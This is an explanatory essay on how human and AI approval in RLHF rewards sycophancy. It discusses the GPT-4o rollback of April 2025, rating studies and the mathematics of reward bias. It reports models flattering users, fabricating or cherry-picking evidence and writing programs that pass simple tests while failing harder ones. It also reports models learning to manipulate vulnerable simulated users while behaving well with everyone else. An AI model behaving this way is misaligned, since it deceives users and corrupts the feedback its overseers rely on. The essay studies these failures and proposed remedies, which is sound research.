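Ratings from another dataset suggest that tone matters less than Arena's win rates imply. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how much they valued seven qualities in AI replies, such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. Up to four models then answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

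The researchers compared answers to the same message and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen. The table shows how ratings changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Positive wording | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | +0.09 |
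| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Validation phrases, such as "great question" and "you are right", made almost no difference on average. The researchers found no stable differences between participants in how they responded to these phrases, so there was no evidence that some people's liking for them was cancelling out other people's irritation. They did find stable differences in how participants responded to length. With a median of six conversations per person, they could have missed modest differences in responses to validation phrases.

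The result doesn't show that flattery is harmless. A list of stock phrases would miss "your argument is unusually mature", and it would count "absolutely" even in "absolutely not". The models also predate the effusive ones of 2025, and half of their answers were 57 words or shorter, which left little room for elaborate praise. As with Arena's votes, nobody varied the tone at random.

The researchers didn't ask participants whether they valued warmth or praise, so the survey can't show whether people who say they dislike flattery reward it anyway. But the comparison shows that people's general priorities reveal little about the text they reward. Participants who considered a quality important tended to favour models that other people saw as strong in it, but on average they didn't give more weight to the wording features the researchers had chosen to represent that quality.

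People's reasons for choosing an answer didn't reveal much about its wording either. The reasons closely matched their impressions of the answer but were only weakly related to its measurable features, including length, which had the strongest association with ratings. Longer answers also seemed more factual to them. Similarly, a student who enjoys a compliment in a review might sincerely say they chose that review because it was helpful.

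More concrete comments were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Asking raters whether they want compliments might therefore predict their ratings better than asking how much they value accuracy, although the study did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users' approval misleading a developer is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which began reaching ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025.

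OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Its results were generally good in offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions. In an A/B test, the small number of users who were given the model seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it.

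Some expert testers who talked with the model worried about changes in its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. But the testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it among its release checks. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

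In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The A/B test correctly showed that people liked the model. But flattery could improve every measure in the test, so none could reveal that what people liked was the problem. A larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. Thumbs-up clicks were also used both to train the model and to evaluate it in the test, so a good result on them was partly what the training had been designed to produce.

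Nobody reported measuring users' moods, so the episode doesn't show that users clicked thumbs-up because flattery had put them in a good mood. A model that fuels anger may also earn approval without making anyone feel better.

User feedback may not have been the main cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. A new signal could weaken the primary one by taking some of its weight, even if the new signal didn't favour flattery. Training the same model again without user feedback would show how much it contributed.

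### After the rollback

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. These changes address the mistaken decision in April, because a tester's unease could now block the release of a popular model.

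The company also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if people enjoy a compliment but later regret acting on it, though it may not if they remain fond of the model that flattered them. In the randomised experiments on interpersonal advice, people were more willing to return to an AI that had taken their side, so a measure based on continued use could still reward flattery.

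Later evaluations have looked for sycophancy directly instead of inferring it from users' approval. In 2026, Anthropic reported on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

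These figures don't show whether models have improved since April 2025, because they concern another company's model and users. They also depend on the classifier's judgment of how much praise an idea deserves, which is hardest to check on subjects such as spirituality.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for *social sycophancy*, which they define as excessive protection of the user's desired self-image. When they presented the same moral conflict from each side, in 48 per cent of cases the models supported whichever person was asking.

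OpenAI released GPT-5 a little over three months after the rollback, and other researchers found that it was still substantially sycophantic on this benchmark when people asked for open-ended advice. OpenAI has since released several more models, so the result is a poor guide to its current ones. But it shows that a company can know about the problem, promise to test for it and still release a model that has it.

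## From altered ratings to trained behaviour

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that a company can train on users' approval and end up with a more sycophantic model, but it didn't show how much the ratings contributed. To measure that, researchers need to trace how a change in raters' choices affects the reward model and, through it, the trained model's outputs.

### From labels to outputs

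Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do this for raters under strain. Suppose raters in their ordinary state choose output A over output B with probability p, and strained raters choose it with probability p + δ. If strained raters supply a share f of the labels, the overall chance that A wins is

(1 − f)·p + f·(p + δ) = p + fδ.

In their example, ordinary raters choose A half the time (p = 0.5), strain raises that rate by 15 percentage points (δ = 0.15), and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters (f = 0.2). A then wins 53 per cent of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't bring that back to 50 per cent.

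To match 53 per cent under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model has to put A's score ahead of B's by

log(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12.

When developers train the language model on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A lead of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the factor is 1.27, so a model that used to write A and B equally often would now write A about 56 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, the factor would be 3.3.

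Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this bias from correlation among raters. People who work for the same company may share schedules, rules and upsetting material, so their labels may resemble one another and carry less information than their number suggests. For groups of n raters whose labels have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of labels is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

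With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so labels from 1,000 raters carry about as much information as 48 independent labels. The margin of error on an even split grows from about 3 points to about 14. The average shift is 3 points whatever the correlation. Correlation makes the bias harder to detect, and raters who work independently can still share it.

The paper suggests that raters strained by poor working conditions and distressing material come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. It makes five predictions:

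- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows as they see more distressing material.
- Trained models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models validate much more than they redirect people towards help or solutions.
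- On prompts at the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

The hypothesis remains untested, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference labelling. Only companies with records of individual raters can test the first prediction. The proposed pilot study would check whether the measures of style work, not whether strain caused the style.

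### When the output causes the shift

The same arithmetic can describe flattery. This extends the paper, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do say that their mechanism applies to any systematic shift in preferences. Let A be a flattering essay review and B a plain one, and let δ be the amount that pleasure at the praise adds to A's chance of winning. Then f is the share of raters who react to the praise. It could be much larger than the share affected by strain, because everyone who judges the flattering review reads the praise.

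| | A fifth of readers react | Every reader reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering review wins | 53% | 65% |
| Its lead in reward | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Increase in its odds after training (λ = 0.5) | 1.27 times | 3.45 times |
| Its share of outputs, if it began at 50% | 56% | 78% |

In the second column, the raters' odds are 65 to 35, or 1.86 to 1, and the logarithm of 1.86 is 0.62. Dividing by a penalty of 0.5 doubles that to 1.24, and exp(1.24) is 3.45.

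The second column is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because some people dislike flattery. If it moves 60 per cent of readers 15 points towards the flattering review, moves 20 per cent of them 15 points away and leaves the rest unmoved, the net shift is 6 points and the odds rise by a factor of 1.62. The 15 points are also an assumption. In the PRISM conversations, stock validating phrases barely changed people's ratings, which would make δ close to zero for such praise.

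A preference for praise in one pair of reviews also has little effect by itself. The reward model learns to score praise highly in general only after training on many different prompts where raters preferred the response with praise.

If the extension is right, some obvious remedies won't help. Shorter shifts and better support might reduce the share of strained raters, but rested raters would still read the same compliments. Developers often check a reward model by testing whether it predicts labels they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this can't reveal a bias shared by the people who supplied both sets of labels. Even a new group of raters might not reveal a bias toward flattery, because the compliments would please them too.

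### Which way training pushes

A flattering review can gain reward for its praise but lose more for missing errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a condition that determines whether training makes such praise more common. The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief, but its theorem covers any trait that an output either has or lacks, including undeserved praise. Training makes the trait more common exactly when, among the original model's outputs, those with the trait have a higher average value of exp(r/λ) than those without it. Here r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If the penalty is strong enough that training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough.

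Suppose a model flatters the student in 20 per cent of its reviews. Flattering reviews gain 0.3 in reward from the pleasure they give raters and lose 0.5 from the errors they miss. With λ at 0.5, this net loss of 0.2 reduces flattery to about 14 per cent of reviews. Without the pleasure, training would have reduced it to about 8 per cent. A developer who sees flattery decline may conclude that the raters are correcting it, even though their pleasure accounts for much of the flattery that remains.

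The effect of training also depends on how common flattering reviews are at the start. If they have a net lead of 0.62, training raises them from 20 per cent of outputs to 46 per cent, but from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent, and reward can't increase them if the model never produces any.

Flattering reviews can earn a lower average reward even if raters prefer them most of the time. Suppose the flattering review wins 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the praise hides a disastrous mistake. Each narrow win adds 0.2 in reward, but the heavy defeat subtracts 4.6, more than the nine wins add together. With a weak penalty, training can still favour flattery, because a few outputs with extremely high rewards then dominate the average of exp(r/λ).

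Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on prompts in which a user either suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

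They also tried *best-of-N*, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the chosen reply agreed with the mistake more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average, and less often on the other prompts.

Best-of-N also shows why none of this requires a model to intend anything. If a model flatters at random in a fifth of its reviews, and the flattering ones always score highest, a developer who generates four reviews and keeps the highest-scoring one will end up with a flattering review 59 per cent of the time. With sixteen reviews, the figure is 97 per cent, though the model hasn't changed. Training does something similar by making the high-scoring kind of output more likely next time.

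Shapira and colleagues suggest that labels may favour agreement because a supportive reply feels kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as happens on Arena and with thumbs-up clicks, but their experiment doesn't test this. The conjecture would fit the behaviour of the NeurIPS authors, who rated favourable reviews of their own papers much more highly than other people's ratings would predict.

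Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to stop agreement rising above its original level. If flattering reviews earn 0.62 more reward, for example, the penalty is 0.62. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The developer would need a reliable detector, which for praise means one that can tell deserved compliments from undeserved ones. The correction also does not remove any flattery the model began with.

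### What the preference data reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters preferred agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how each feature changed the chance that a rater chose a reply. No single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful replies. If raters were otherwise evenly split, a 6-point increase would give the favoured reply a reward about 0.24 higher.

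Users are often right, so matching their beliefs isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets, one of them from the same Anthropic collection. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows how many percentage points more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

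| | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data, much of the apparent reward for agreement may be a reward for correctness. Arena's voters, however, favoured agreement most strongly where it was wrong, in moral and personal matters. This fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, since the voters were usually judging replies to their own questions. But the three datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions. Community Alignment, for instance, recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

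Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery. They add that even justified agreement could skew a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong.

None of these data record how the raters felt.

### Training on people's approval

Sharma and colleagues also examined training guided by Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model's feedback came to depend more on whether the user liked a text, and the model more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N with the same reward model made these repeated mistakes less common, but it still chose more sycophantic replies than Best-of-N with a version of the reward model prompted with a request for truthful answers. This resembles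 the invented case in which flattery falls to 14 per cent when it could have fallen to 8.

Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it. If the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but it remained.

In another test, the researchers wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the reward model preferred a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception over an explained correction 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they could not look anything up, so they could prefer a convincing falsehood without being flattered by it.

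Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether training a model made people worse at judging its outputs. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to decide whether the outputs were correct. Raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

Raters approved more outputs after the model was trained, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. Raters approved 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent before training, and 47.9 per cent of wrong programs, up from 29.6 per cent.

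The trained models made up or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Unlike flattery, these outputs gave the raters apparently good reasons to approve. The raters' time limit may have made them easier to mislead, but the limit was the same before and after training. The study did not measure mood or arousal, so it gives no evidence that training exploited the raters' feelings.

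The result is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique from ICLR's 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the figures from Wen and colleagues are poor evidence of how much ordinary training teaches models to do so.

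In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, which is closer to training on thumbs-up clicks. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users whose approval they could win that way. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Safety training and AI judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

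The 2 per cent figure matters for the earlier arithmetic. If a model flatters everyone and 2 per cent of users react with a shift of 15 points, the average shift is only 0.3 points. If the model can tell who will react, f is close to 1 for those users, but an average over all users does not show this. Because simulated users have no moods, the experiments show what a model can learn from exploitable feedback but do not measure how often real people give it.

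AI judges can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. Replacing human raters with AI judges would remove the raters' moods from the labels, but the judges' instructions could still favour pleasing replies.

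### Which version of the rater should count

These studies treat inflated ratings as errors in the data. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the fact that reading an output slightly changes the person rating it. The paper describes a person by a "cognitive state" that covers anything affecting their evaluations, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The developer then has to decide which state's evaluations count.

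In the paper's main example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially rate this −100, but once converted he rates further conspiracy material +100 each time. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment, converting him produces a higher total when there are more than two steps.

They argue that ordinary RLHF is closest to an objective that uses only the person's final state, because raters judge an output after it has affected them. They say a model trained this way may try to win raters over by any means that works, including flattery.

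In the earlier model of mood and verdicts, the student gives the plain essay review one point more than the flattering one when scoring both in the same mood, whether neutral or pleased. The flattering review scores higher only when the student scores each review in the mood it produces. Training on those scores therefore rewards the flattering review, even though the student would prefer the plain one in either mood.

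Using the person's initial state would fix this case but cause problems in others. A patient who doesn't yet know that taking warfarin with ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding might consider a warning about it needlessly alarming. Judging the warning by the patient's initial state would ignore what they learned from it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. One allows only behaviour that the person would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing, in every state they could reach. That would respect both versions of the student, but with Bob it permits only inaction. The researchers conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Making the system consider only the next step doesn't solve the problem, since a compliment can sway an evaluator within a single reply.

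To apply any of these objectives fully, a developer would need to know how the rater would score outputs in each state and how each output changes that state. For flattery, the developer would need to know how strongly mood affects the verdict and how much the output lifts mood, the two quantities in the earlier model. The paper assumes that the developer knows both, and that the question of what would happen if the AI did nothing has a meaningful answer.

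### Removing the reward for changing the rater

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to stop rewarding an agent for influence that passes through a particular part of the world. They call a part *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. Their examples include people's preferences and political beliefs. A rater's mood could be treated the same way.

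Their *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward for an output, the developer replaces the mood it would produce with the mood that some default output would have produced. If the default is the plain review, which leaves mood at zero, the flattering review, with its quality of 5, earns

5 + 0.8 × 0 = 5,

and the plain one earns 6. Cheering up the student no longer brings any reward.

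Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but finds someone standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way round for 1 point. It still uses the short path if the person falls in by accident. The objective removes the reason to push but doesn't make the agent care about the person.

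Under one definition, an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so. This depends on the objective and the agent's behaviour, so a developer can apply the definition without knowing what, if anything, goes on inside the model.

To use the method, the developer needs a causal map of how outputs, mood and scores affect one another, a way to observe or estimate the rater's mood, and a forecast of that mood after a default output. Farquhar and colleagues suggest basing the forecast on a trusted default policy, a rule for how mood normally changes, or the current mood. For effects over more than one step, the developer can't find the answer from experiments alone, but can find it with a simulation. The mathematics also assumes that unmeasured influences on mood and on scores are independent of each other. That assumption would fail for raters who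 are both easily pleased and easily swayed.

Even a perfect version could leave some flattery behind. When the researchers treated users' interests as delicate in a simulated recommendation system, those interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. They still drifted because simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Likewise, if cheerful reviews happen to contain better suggestions, training for better suggestions could make reviews more cheerful without any reward for cheerfulness.

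The objective also blocks justified influence. If a developer treats all fear as delicate, the model gets no reward for alarming a patient with a warning about combining warfarin and ibuprofen, even if alarm is what stops the patient from taking the ibuprofen. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and they leave it to the developer.
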